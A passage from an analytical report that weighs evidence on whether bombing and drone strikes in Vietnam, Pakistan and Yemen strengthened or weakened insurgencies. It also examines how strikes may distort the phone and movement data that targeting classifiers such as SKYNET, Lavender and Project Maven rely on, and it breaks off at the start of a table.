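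Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Marines, on one side, placed small units in villages and supported schools and clinics, while the Army, on the other, relied more on heavy firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer insurgent attacks and were less likely to contain armed insurgents. This is consistent with the bombing results, but the comparison covers only 302 hamlets, and the two services may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out.

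Evidence from other wars is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite research finding that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgency forces preceded more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. They also cite a 2009 study by Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in Chechen villages after Russian shelling that he argued was close to random. The Vietnamese result is therefore good evidence that bombing chosen by a crude score can strengthen an insurgency, but it does not show that force generally does so.

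## Drone strikes in Pakistan and why the estimates conflict

A drone can hit one house or one car, so drone strikes should avoid much of the harm that imprecise bombing did in Vietnam. The US carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and researchers have tried to work out whether they weakened or strengthened militant groups. Their estimates range from slightly fewer attacks in the week of a strike to about 30 extra attacks in the week after it.

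These studies are evidence about an intervention, but no public source shows that a machine-learned classifier chose the targets. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, describe two kinds of strike. In "personality strikes", the US attacked people it had identified. From 2008 it also used "signature strikes" against people whose behaviour fitted a pattern it associated with militants. A signature is a kind of classification rule, but the rule is secret, so researchers can't use its cut-off as Dell and Querubin used the hamlet thresholds. They have had to use other comparisons, and much of their disagreement comes from which ones they chose.

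Nearly all the strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region on the Afghan border, and 93% hit two of its districts, North and South Waziristan. The main targets were al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, which fights in Afghanistan.

### Rival predictions

*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) describes several ways a strike could make a militant group's attacks rarer and less deadly. It could disrupt the group, because militants who fear drones find it harder to move and work together. It could degrade the group by killing leaders whose replacements are less able. It could also deter recruits.

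Strikes might also displace militants. In a captured letter, Osama bin Laden advised his followers to move to Afghanistan's Kunar province, where mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft. Other militants went to Pakistani cities. Civilians may leave too. *Hidden Costs of Precision*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that about one in twenty left within a day of a strike in Yemen.

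Backlash could come from new recruits angered by the strikes or from existing members who retaliate. A leader's death might also set off a violent contest to succeed him. If militants respond by carrying out planned attacks early, attacks would rise at first and then fall, leaving the total unchanged.

### Fewer attacks in the week of a strike

Johnston and Sarbahi counted drone strikes and terrorist attacks in each of the region's seven districts, called agencies, for every week from January 2007 to September 2011. Their attack data cover violence against civilians and other non-combatants. They compared each agency with itself in other weeks and with the other agencies in the same week.

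Agencies averaged 0.88 attacks a week overall and 0.68 in weeks with a strike. Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that one strike a week would cut the number of people killed or injured from 2.77 to 1.73, though they think this probably overstates what drones could achieve. Strikes that killed a senior militant were associated with a further drop in attacks. They found no significant rise in attacks within 150 kilometres of the agencies hit, and so no sign that attacks had shifted to nearby areas. They found no clear effect beyond the week of the strike and had no data on recruitment.

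They argue that the exact week of a strike depends largely on chance, such as cloudy weather, a shortage of drones or the working hours of the officials who approve strikes. Mahmood and Jetter question this, because militants who are reorganising may hold many meetings, which makes them easier to hit, and may also be too busy to attack anyone. The week of the strike would then be quiet whether or not the strike had any effect. The bias could also run the other way if the US strikes when it expects an attack. Weekly data make this harder to sort out, because some of the attacks in a strike's week happened before the strike.

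The comparison between agencies can also hide a backlash. Suppose a strike prevents 0.5 attacks in the agency it hits, but anger at the strike causes 0.2 extra attacks in each of the seven agencies. Attacks fall by 0.3 in the agency that was hit and rise by 0.2 in each of the other six. The comparison shows a reduction of 0.5, although the region has had 0.9 more attacks in total. The comparison misses any response that spreads evenly across the region, as well as any response in distant cities.

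### Wind as an instrument

To get around these problems, Mahmood and Jetter used wind as an instrument for strikes. Drones are light, and according to a US military guide, a typical one can't operate in crosswinds above 15 knots (about 28 km/h). They used daily records of the strongest gusts in Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, for the 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016. Their outcome for each day was the average daily number of terrorist attacks across all of Pakistan over the following week.

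In an ordinary regression, one strike was associated with only 0.05 fewer attacks a day over the next week (standard error 0.05). The estimate using the instrument was that one strike caused 4.4 extra attacks a day (standard error 1.6).

The second figure comes from dividing one small number by another. When gusts were 10 km/h stronger, there were about 0.021 fewer strikes that day. The estimate implies about 0.092 fewer attacks a day over the following week. If wind affects attacks only by preventing strikes, each prevented strike means 0.092/0.021, or about 4.4, fewer attacks a day that week.

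Most of the extra attacks were bombings and assaults, which take less planning than kidnappings and assassinations. Attacks on government targets increased the most. Strikes did not predict attacks in neighbouring Afghanistan, which is evidence against a regional trend driving both the strikes and the attacks.

The weak point is the assumption that wind is linked to attacks only through drone strikes. Pakistan averaged 2.85 attacks a day, so 0.092 is about 3% of that average. If strong winds coincided with 3% fewer attacks for any other reason, that would produce the whole result. *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, by the political scientist Jonathan Mellon, lists well over a hundred variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could violate this assumption in a study that uses weather as an instrument.

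Mahmood and Jetter tested for a direct link by checking whether wind predicted attacks on the same day, and found no significant relationship. They estimated that gusts 10 km/h stronger were associated with 0.05 fewer attacks, with a 95% interval from 0.15 fewer to 0.05 more. A direct effect of 0.092 fewer attacks is within that range, so the test can't rule out an error large enough to matter.

### More attacks than Pakistan recorded

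The estimate of 4.4 extra attacks a day can't hold for every strike. Over seven days, 4.377 extra attacks a day adds up to about 31 per strike, or about 12,900 for 420 strikes. The database recorded only 11,461 attacks in the whole period, from all causes.

The ordinary regression leads to the same conclusion. In that regression, the week after a strike had about as many attacks as any other week, roughly 2.85 a day. If the strike had added 4.4 attacks a day, there would have been about −1.5 a day without it, which is impossible.

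Mahmood and Jetter make a different calculation and attribute 16% of all attacks, and 2,964 deaths, to the strikes. They multiply 4.377 by the average number of strikes per day, about 0.10, and compare the result with 2.85. This counts the effect of only one day's strikes. In their model, the number of attacks on a given day depends on the strikes on each of the previous seven days, so the share should be about seven times as large, or 112%.

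Persistent weather could explain part of the gap. Calm days often come in spells, so a calm day tends to be followed by more days with extra strikes, but the method counts all the later attacks as effects of the first day's strikes. If each strike in the calculation actually represented about seven, the 16% would be roughly right. The 4.4 would then be the effect of a week of extra strikes, and a single strike would cause about four attacks in total.

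The paper's weekly analysis is hard to interpret because its estimate of 4.08 attacks per strike could be a weekly total or a daily average. The heading describes the outcome as attacks in the next seven days. If that means a weekly total, 420 strikes caused about 1,700 attacks, or 15% of those recorded, which is believable but a seventh of what the daily analysis implies. If it means a daily average, the estimate has the same problem as the main one.

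The journal version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), uses a smaller coefficient of 2.93. It leads to the following totals.

| | 2019 working paper | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks per day for a week, per strike | 4.38 | 2.93 |
| Extra attacks per strike | 31 | 20 |
| Extra attacks from 420 strikes | 12,900 | 8,600 |
| Share of the 11,461 recorded attacks | 112% | 75% |
| Share if each strike's effect counts for one day only | 16% | 11% |

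The article's abstract says strikes caused "up to 19%" of attacks, while *Killing to Multiply?*, a summary of the research, gives 10.7% to 12.5%. The 10.7% figure matches the one-day method in the last row.

Drone strikes could have caused 75% of all attacks, but that would mean that Pakistan's insurgency was mostly a reaction to drones, and that almost no attacks in the week after a strike had any other cause. The effect could also be much smaller, since the 95% interval around 2.93 runs from 0.9 to 4.9, or 24% to 126% of all attacks.

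The estimate could also be right, but only for strikes that depended on the wind. The CIA might attack a senior leader whenever a drone can fly, but call off a strike on unknown men if the wind picks up. If only 50 of the 420 strikes depended on the wind, and each caused 31 attacks, they would account for about 1,500 attacks in total. Nobody outside the programme knows how many such strikes there were or whom they hit.

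### Calm years and windy years

In *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced every result in the published analysis. The results also held in three of four further checks, including one with no control variables and one with automatically chosen controls.

The remaining check allowed each year to have its own average level of strikes and attacks, and the link between wind and strikes disappeared. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of that link's strength, fell from 19.4 to 1.06. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. In 2013 and 2014, strikes were if anything more common on windier days.

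Most of the original link between wind and strikes came from differences between years. Strikes were more frequent in the calmer years, but within a given year a calm day was not reliably more likely to have a strike. This undermines the reason for using wind, which was that it affects whether a drone can fly on a particular day.

An invented example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose a year with little wind has 0.3 strikes and 5 attacks a day, and a windy year has 0.1 strikes and 3 attacks. Dividing the difference in attacks by the difference in strikes gives an estimate that each strike causes 10 attacks a day. But the less windy year may have had more attacks because it fell at the height of an insurgency. Mahmood and Jetter controlled for a steady trend over time, but a linear trend can't account for violence that rises for years and then falls. In Pakistan, strikes peaked in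 2010 and attacks in early 2013.

A slow-moving cause of this kind would also explain why the daily effect stayed about the same when Mahmood and Jetter extended the window to 60 days. A difference between calm and violent years would look equally large over a week or two months. Mahmood and Jetter take the steady effect as evidence that strikes add attacks and do not merely bring them forward. But 4.4 extra attacks a day for 60 days, after each of 420 strikes, would come to about 110,000, nearly ten times the number recorded.

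With the yearly averages included, the estimate became −3.7 attacks a day, with a standard error of 5.1. The interval runs from −14 to +6, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether strikes reduced or increased terrorism.

Other choices in the 2019 paper also changed the estimate considerably. Adding an indicator for the period after bin Laden's death lowered it from 4.4 to 2.7, and controlling for attacks in Afghanistan raised it to 6.1. An index that combined wind with rain and cloud predicted strikes much better, with an F-statistic of 61, and gave an estimate of 1.7. That figure implies about 4,900 attacks, or 43% of the total. It is more plausible than the main estimate, but a strong instrument can still be invalid, and no one has published a check of whether this one holds up after accounting for yearly averages.

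### Clouds, a closed airbase and suicide bombings

Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, used different instruments and a narrower outcome. They studied strikes in North Waziristan and suicide bombings across Pakistan, week by week, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. One instrument combined cloud cover with rainfall, since both can block a drone's camera and the laser that guides its missiles. The other was the closure of Shamsi airbase, which the US used for drone flights until Pakistan ended its access in late 2011, after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers.

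They found no significant relationship between strikes and suicide bombings without the instruments. When they used the instruments, they estimated that each strike caused 0.37 to 0.46 suicide bombings within the same week and about 1.6 within four weeks. Most of the extra bombings happened 100 to 300 kilometres from North Waziristan, and the effect faded out by 400 kilometres. This could explain why Johnston and Sarbahi missed the increase, since they looked no further than 150 kilometres from the agencies hit.

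As with the wind study, multiplying the estimated effect per strike by the number of strikes gives too large a total. Over the 442 weeks, there were about 297 strikes in North Waziristan and 407 suicide bombings in Pakistan. At 1.55 bombings per strike, the lower of the two four-week estimates, the strikes would have caused 460 bombings, more than occurred, so the four-week estimates are too large to describe the average strike. Saeed and Spagat attribute 27% to 33% of suicide bombings to the strikes, which matches their one-week estimates.

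The airbase closure is also a questionable instrument. The variable is 0 before the closure and 1 afterwards, so estimates that use it rest partly on a comparison of two periods that differed in many ways. The deaths of 24 soldiers, which led to the closure, could also have affected militants directly, because they angered many Pakistanis and strained the government's relations with the US. Saeed and Spagat included indicators for some years and for major Pakistani offensives, which accounts for some of these differences but not all.

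Both studies that use weather find a backlash, but they disagree on suicide bombings. Mahmood and Jetter found no significant rise in suicide attacks within two months of a strike and suggest that a bomber may take longer to prepare. Saeed and Spagat found a rise within a week. Both results could be true if the wind and the clouds prevented different strikes, but it is at least as likely that one or both instruments are misleading.

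### Hits, misses and the threat of being watched

In a 2021 study that Saeed and Spagat describe, Anouk Rigterink compared drone strikes that killed the terrorist leader they targeted with strikes that missed him, rather than relying on weather. If a hit or a miss is mostly luck, groups whose leaders were killed should otherwise be similar to groups whose leaders survived. She found more terrorist attacks after hits and thinks the main reason is that groups splinter and members become harder to control when a leader dies.

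This comparison is more convincing than the one between calm and windy days because it holds the decision to strike fixed. But it measures only the effect of killing the leader once the missile has been fired. Both sets of groups experienced a strike, so any anger or fear that a strike causes whether or not it hits the leader cancels out.

Saeed and Spagat also estimate that strikes that killed a leader provoked more suicide bombings than other strikes, but that result is only weakly significant. Johnston and Sarbahi instead found fewer attacks in weeks when a leader died. They compared those weeks with weeks without such a death, so their result depends much more on whether the timing of successful strikes was accidental.

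David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique examined the order of drone strikes and Taliban attacks between 2007 and 2011. As Mahmood and Jetter report, Taliban attacks rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second. Militants would produce this pattern if they brought planned attacks forward, or if a short burst of retaliation used up their weapons and people. Researchers who counted attacks for only one week after each strike would find only the increase.

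Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied the whole drone programme, including surveillance. They concluded that the programme substantially reduced violence in and around the tribal areas, and that about three-quarters of the reduction came from militants' fear of being hit. Groups restricted their movements and trusted each other less, even when no strike took place.

A study that compares weeks with strikes to weeks without them cannot detect the effect of constant surveillance. Suppose a district would have 10 attacks a week without drones. Constant surveillance cuts this to 6, and each strike then provokes one extra attack. A week with a strike has 7 attacks and a week without one has 6, so strikes appear to increase violence, although the programme as a whole has reduced it. An official deciding whether to launch one more strike would expect an extra attack, while an official deciding whether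 to end the programme would expect attacks to rise to 10 a week.

### Sources of the disagreement

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Agencies and weeks with and without strikes | Attacks on non-combatants | Tribal areas, 2007–2011 | Fewer attacks in the same week |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Order of strikes and attacks | Taliban attacks | Pakistan, 2007–2011 | More in week one, fewer in week two |
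| Mahmood and Jetter | Calmer and windier days | All terrorist attacks | Pakistan, 2006–2016 | More for up to 60 days |
| Saeed and Spagat | Clear and cloudy weeks, before and after a base closure | Suicide bombings | Pakistan, 2008–2016 | More for up to four weeks |
| Rigterink | Leaders hit and leaders missed | Terrorist attacks | Pakistan | More after hits |
| Mir and Moore | The whole programme, including surveillance | Militant violence | Tribal areas and nearby | Less violence |

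Several of these results can be true together. A strike could keep militants in the struck agency indoors for a week while sympathisers elsewhere plant bombs. Erik Gartzke and James Walsh have argued that strikes also pushed militants out of the tribal areas and into cities, which would lower violence in the tribal areas and raise it in the cities.

Geography can't explain the whole conflict. When Mahmood and Jetter looked only at the tribal areas, they still estimated 1.7 more attacks per day after a strike, while Johnston and Sarbahi found a decrease there. The choice of outcome may account for some of the difference. Mahmood and Jetter's data include attacks on soldiers and police, which were among the types of attack that increased most, and Johnston and Sarbahi's data mostly leave them out. The rest probably comes from the methods. Johnston and Sarbahi treat the week of a strike as close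 to random, while Mahmood and Jetter rely on an instrument that stops working when the model gives each year its own average.

### Attacks and membership

The break-even calculation for recruitment requires a count of a militant group's members, which none of these studies made. The number of attacks is not a reliable substitute, because it also depends on how active the members are. If a group of 1,000 that carries out 50 attacks a month grows to 1,100 but most members hide, attacks might fall to 40. If it shrinks to 900 but the remaining members want revenge, attacks might rise to 60.

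Mahmood and Jetter looked for signs that ordinary Pakistanis were becoming more sympathetic to militants. They estimated that strikes led to angrier newspaper articles about the US, more protests, and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". The published version also found more positive emotion in articles about drones, which suggests the public was divided. All of these estimates depend on wind and are inflated in the same way. The low end of their range for protests is two extra a day for a week after each strike. Over 420 strikes, that would be 5,880 extra protests, but the database they used contains only 3,745 protests in total.

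Searching the web is very different from joining an armed group. Some of the people searching may have been frightened, or just curious about the news.

Surveys give conflicting impressions. According to Saeed and Spagat, a 2010 poll in the tribal areas found that about 90% of people opposed US military operations there. Aqil Shah later asked residents of North Waziristan whether drone strikes created new militants, and 71% said no and 8% said yes. Many of his respondents were elders, officials, lawyers or journalists. The Taliban often targeted such people, so they may have welcomed the strikes more than their neighbours did. Respondents to the 2010 poll may have feared that militants would punish them for voicing support for the US.

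Neither survey settles whether the strikes drove recruitment, because a movement can grow by recruiting a tiny share of the population. If the tribal areas had about 3 million people and a strike campaign persuaded one in a thousand to take up arms, that would produce 3,000 recruits, roughly equal to the highest estimate of militants killed by the strikes. A poll of a thousand people could easily miss them. Individual cases do exist. Saeed and Spagat quote a man whose neighbour lost his mother and three siblings in a drone strike and then drove a car bomb into an army convoy.

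Edward Kaplan, Alex Mintz, Shaul Mishal and Claudio Samban tried to estimate recruitment itself in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (2005). In their "terror-stock" model, the stock is the number of people available to carry out attacks, which is not observed directly. Arrests and killings reduce the stock, recruitment adds to it, and the rate of attacks depends on its size. They fitted the model to data on Israeli operations and Palestinian suicide bombings.

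Suppose, for example, that a group has 100 available members and carries out 5 attacks a month, or 0.05 per member. If the army kills 10 members and nobody joins, there should be 4.5 attacks the next month. If there are 5.5 instead, the model's estimate would be 110 available members. That means 20 people have joined, or two for each member killed.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that Israel's targeted killings drew enough recruits to raise the rate of suicide bombings, while arrests seemed to lower it. They found this link for the deaths of suspected terrorists but not for those of Palestinian civilians. If that is right, killing only actual members would not prevent recruitment.

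The model can't separate recruitment from retaliation, though. In the example, the 90 surviving members would also produce 5.5 attacks if each became 22% more active and nobody joined. Distinguishing the two would take an independent measure of membership, such as captured payrolls or interviews with defectors. The Israeli results may also not apply to Pakistan, where the US could rarely arrest people in the areas it was striking.

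### What the studies support together

The studies show no sign that a typical strike produced a lasting fall in attacks across Pakistan. The reduction Johnston and Sarbahi found is local and lasts a week, and the larger one Mir and Moore found comes mainly from constant surveillance. A typical strike is also very unlikely to have caused 20 or 30 attacks, because there were too few attacks in total.

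Some retaliation seems likely, because Jaeger and Siddique, Rigterink, and Saeed and Spagat all found more violence after at least some strikes, even though they used quite different comparisons. The size of the effect is unknown and probably differs between a strike that kills a commander and one that kills a few unidentified men.

The studies don't show whether the militant groups ended up larger or smaller. A better estimate would need the programme's own records, including strikes that officials approved but then called off because of weather, technical faults or a lack of drones. Researchers could then compare what happened after the cancelled strikes with what happened after similar strikes that went ahead, instead of using the wind in Miran Shah to guess which strikes the weather had prevented.

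## How strikes alter the data that targeting systems read

Drone strikes change how people nearby move and whom they call. Intelligence agencies have searched records of movement and phone calls for signs of militancy. When a government both carries out strikes and searches these records, its strikes can alter the data it uses to look for more targets.

### What people near 74 strikes did

Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, measured how strikes changed phone data in Yemen. They had one phone company's records of over 12 billion calls and texts from about 6 million customers, from January 2010 to October 2012. Each record gives the time, coded identities for the two people, and the phone masts that handled the call, which roughly locate them. The researchers studied 74 of the 108 known US strikes in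 that period and left out the other 34, which hit rural areas without phone coverage.

The study counted people as exposed if they made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened. For each exposed person, it added up the distances between the phone masts used in consecutive records each day. It then compared the days around the strike with a baseline two days before it.

On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled 6.47 km further than usual (standard error 1.26), a rise of 24%. Three weeks later they were still travelling 2.47 km a day more than usual. About 4,500 people, or 5.3% of those exposed, left the area for at least a day. Half returned within five days, but roughly a quarter stayed away for over a month.

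Nearly 90% of the strikes killed no civilians, according to counts based largely on local news reports, so civilian deaths can't explain most of this movement. But a strike that killed ten civilians was associated with about 41 more month-long displacements than a strike that killed none. Bertolotti and colleagues think almost everyone who left was a civilian, because 97% went to government-held territory, while al-Qaeda's fighters usually retreated to their own strongholds.

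People also used their phones more. Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication*, used software that detects unusual activity and found sharp but localised jumps in communication after strikes in Yemen. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article on the later work reports that call volume within 15 miles doubled in the first hour. Exposed people called another 84,000 people within 80 minutes, and the increase was detectable up to three steps away from anyone who had been near the strike.

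### How far to trust the Yemen figures

The event study assumes that people did not see the strikes coming and that nothing else made them move at the same time. Movement was flat in the week before strikes, which supports the first assumption. To test the second, the researchers checked that strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known US ground operations. Yemeni government offensives are a bigger concern, because the strikes peaked during them and an advancing army also makes people leave.

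Some of the 24% could reflect a change in the records rather than in people's movements. The company records a phone's location only when someone uses it. Suppose a man drives 10 km to work every day and makes one call, from the office. His recorded distance is zero. If he makes a second call from home on the day of a strike, it becomes 10 km, although he has made the same journey. Calls doubled near the strikes, so the extra calls could account for part of the first day's jump. They are a much less likely explanation for people whose phones were still far away a month later.

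Bertolotti and colleagues also compared the strikes with five other violent events, such as bombings. On average, 1.7% of the people exposed to those events left, and nobody stayed away for more than 30 days. The researchers conclude that drones displace more people than other violence of similar size. I am cautious about this conclusion because their percentages imply that people near the drone strikes normally travelled about 27 km a day, compared with 5 to 9 km near the other events. People who travel that far may find it easier to leave, or may have been passing through.

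The data also miss about half of Yemeni adults, and families often shared a phone. But these problems seem unlikely to account for the whole month of displacement, so the basic finding is probably right.

### Systems that look for militants in movement and contacts

The Washington Post reported in April 2012 that the White House had also approved signature strikes, which rely on patterns of behaviour, in Yemen. The last months of the phone data therefore probably cover some of these strikes. The patterns the Post described included gathering at a known al-Qaeda compound and unloading explosives. Sceptical officials told the New York Times that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. Neither account describes a machine-learned score.

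The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a classifier to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan, according to NSA slides from June 2012 that The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). Analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers and used 80 features of calls and travel to look for others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones.

The analysts tested the method by hiding each courier in turn, training on the rest, and comparing the hidden courier's phone score with the scores of 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed were innocent. The better of their first two classifiers wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones at a setting that found half of the couriers. There were only seven couriers, so this estimate of sensitivity rests on three or four phones and is very rough. After the analysts added more training examples, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

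Those rates are low, but couriers are also rare. Suppose 200 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the classifier found 100 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, it would also flag about 99,000 innocent people, for a precision of 0.1%. At 0.008%, it would flag 4,400, for a precision of about 2%. The NSA did not have to act on everyone above that threshold, and the slides concentrate on the 500 highest scores.

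The extra training examples came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. So the classifier partly learned to reproduce the analysts' idea of how a courier travels. When they ran it on all 55 million phones, they were reassured that 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They described unmonitored phones with interesting travel as discoveries. In that run, they had no obvious way to recognize an innocent person's high score as a mistake.

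Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one of the high scorers. The slides describe him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel to them and call people who know them, much as a courier does.

A second set of slides published by The Intercept lists other behaviour the agency looked for, including taking overnight trips, moving permanently, frequently switching off a phone, and being one or two contacts away from a suspect. Analysts reviewed the results. Neither set mentions air strikes, so the slides don't show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score.

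Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system, shows a more direct link to strikes. Based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats the magazine's figure of 37,000 potential targets and quotes an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine, the army accepted the system's output after a sample check suggested it was right about 90% of the time.

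The Israeli military disputed this account, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. No outside researcher has been able to examine it. The dispute is mostly about how much officers relied on the output, and the system could use records of movement and contacts under either account.

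### Whether a strike makes civilians look suspicious

Some of what people did in Yemen resembles what the NSA was looking for in Pakistan.

| What exposed people did | Related behaviour on the NSA's list | Likely effect on suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Left the area for at least a day | Overnight trips | Up |
| Stayed away for over a month | Permanent move | Up |
| Called relatives and friends | Contacts in common with suspects | Up, if any of those people are suspects |
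| Made more calls | Low use, incoming calls only | Down |

A system of this kind could therefore wrongly flag more civilians after a strike. Suppose a classifier with SKYNET's 0.18% false positive rate scored the roughly 85,000 people exposed in Yemen. It would wrongly flag about 153. If leaving home made a person ten times as likely to be flagged, the 4,500 who left, about one in twenty, would account for 81 false flags instead of 8. The total would rise by almost half, to about 226.

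The tenfold figure is invented, and the real factor could be below one. Most displaced people went to government-held areas, which might make them look less suspicious. Analysts also know where the missiles landed and could discount sudden movement nearby. No public study has measured how strikes affect anyone's score.

Bertolotti and colleagues write that US planners do not use aggregate mobility data when planning or approving strikes, which supports their argument that crowd movements did not cause the strikes. Strikes could still have affected individual scores, because SKYNET followed individual phones, and the researchers note that phone data can confirm where a particular target is. Their source for the claim about planners dates from 2012. Militaries can also use aggregate data. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it has documented several automated tools that Israel uses in Gaza, and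 its 2024 analysis described one that tracked phones to monitor the evacuation of the north.

Lavender may have a worse version of the same problem. A book on such systems by a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, quoted by +972, suggests raising people's ratings if they often change their phone or address, but civilians in a bombed city do both. One of the magazine's sources said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose contact with relatives, or give their phone to a friend.

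Strikes may also make militants harder to find. In Pakistan, fear of drones led them to move and communicate less, so a classifier trained on their earlier habits would miss more of them. Militants may also feed it false signals. During the Vietnam War, the US scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos to find supply convoys, but the enemy easily fooled the sensors, as Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) recall in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that targeting systems discard context about people, including how they came to the system's attention. Without that context, a man who sleeps in four different houses because a strike destroyed his own can look just like one who is hiding.

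In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that AI widens the set of people and things that a military treats as legitimate targets, for instance by flagging a vehicle for "anomalous" movement. Movement caused by earlier strikes would be one source of such anomalies, though Dorsey and Moffett don't discuss it.

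### Who counts as a militant after a strike

A strike can also affect the labels. The New York Times reported in May 2012, citing several officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The US government rejected this description in a 2016 summary of its strikes, saying it did not automatically treat every military-age man near a target as a combatant.

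If the Times was right, the rule is a clear case of label circularity, because men are recorded as militants on the basis of having been killed in the strike. Suppose a strike kills two militants, four other men, a woman and a child. The record would list six militants and two civilians, so the apparent precision would be 75% when the true figure is 25%. If all eight had been men, the apparent precision would be 100% whoever they were. Correcting the record requires someone to look for evidence about the dead, which is least likely when nobody knew their names before the strike.

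If an agency wrongly records a dead farmer as a militant, the error could spread through contact data. Everyone who regularly called him would appear to be one step from a known militant, and his call records may become a training example. There is no public evidence that casualty counts have entered a model this way.

On 1 April 2018 the US military hit a vehicle near the town of El Buur, Somalia, and announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reports, but the military took a year to admit it. A Pentagon inquiry found that the strike had followed standard procedure, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Before the admission, anyone who used the military's figures would have counted all five labels as correct, a precision of 100%, when the true figure was 60% at best.

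Amnesty International interviewed 150 people about other strikes in Somalia, and none had spoken to a Somali or American official about the attacks. Its adviser Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as Amnesty could tell, the US military did not investigate on the ground there.

This problem also affects the Yemen study, which used outside casualty counts. If local reports repeated officials' claims that the dead were militants, some strikes listed as killing no civilians did kill civilians, and the study would overstate how much displacement happens without civilian deaths.

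### AI in targeting since 2017

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which Maven detected a vehicle in Syria that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim.

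The military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises what Shabibi's investigation found there.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia and let less senior officers approve them, so it's impossible to tell how much of either increase came from the software. Shabibi acknowledges this. The figures are only weak evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because harm might have risen even more without it.

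Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and officials may not know either. In February 2024 the US hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said machine learning had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. These statements do not rule out the use of AI in the strike.

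Some of the missing information about which strikes relied on AI may exist. Airwars reports that the agency running Maven has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If such notices stayed with a target through to the strike record, investigators could identify those strikes.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave long-term status to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines Maven's detections with other intelligence. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The system has also used Anthropic's language model Claude, but the Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), signed a contract with OpenAI. Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster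 than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

Poor records of which strikes used AI make the effect of AI look smaller than it is. Suppose strikes that use AI harm civilians 20% of the time, other strikes do so 10% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If researchers put a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, they will find rates of 17.5% and 12.5%, a gap half the true size. If they can only guess, both groups will show 15%.

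Perfect records of the war in Iran would not help much. If almost every strike used Maven, there are few others for comparison, and those were probably unusual in other ways. Earlier wars offer more variation in whether strikes used AI, but the military may no longer be able to tell which ones did.

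## Warning signs and how to respond

If an institution records which actions its classifier prompted, it can watch for signs that those actions are changing the population. For each sign, the table lists an innocent explanation that could produce much the same pattern, and a check that can usually show which explanation is right.

| Sign | In the data | Innocent explanation | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
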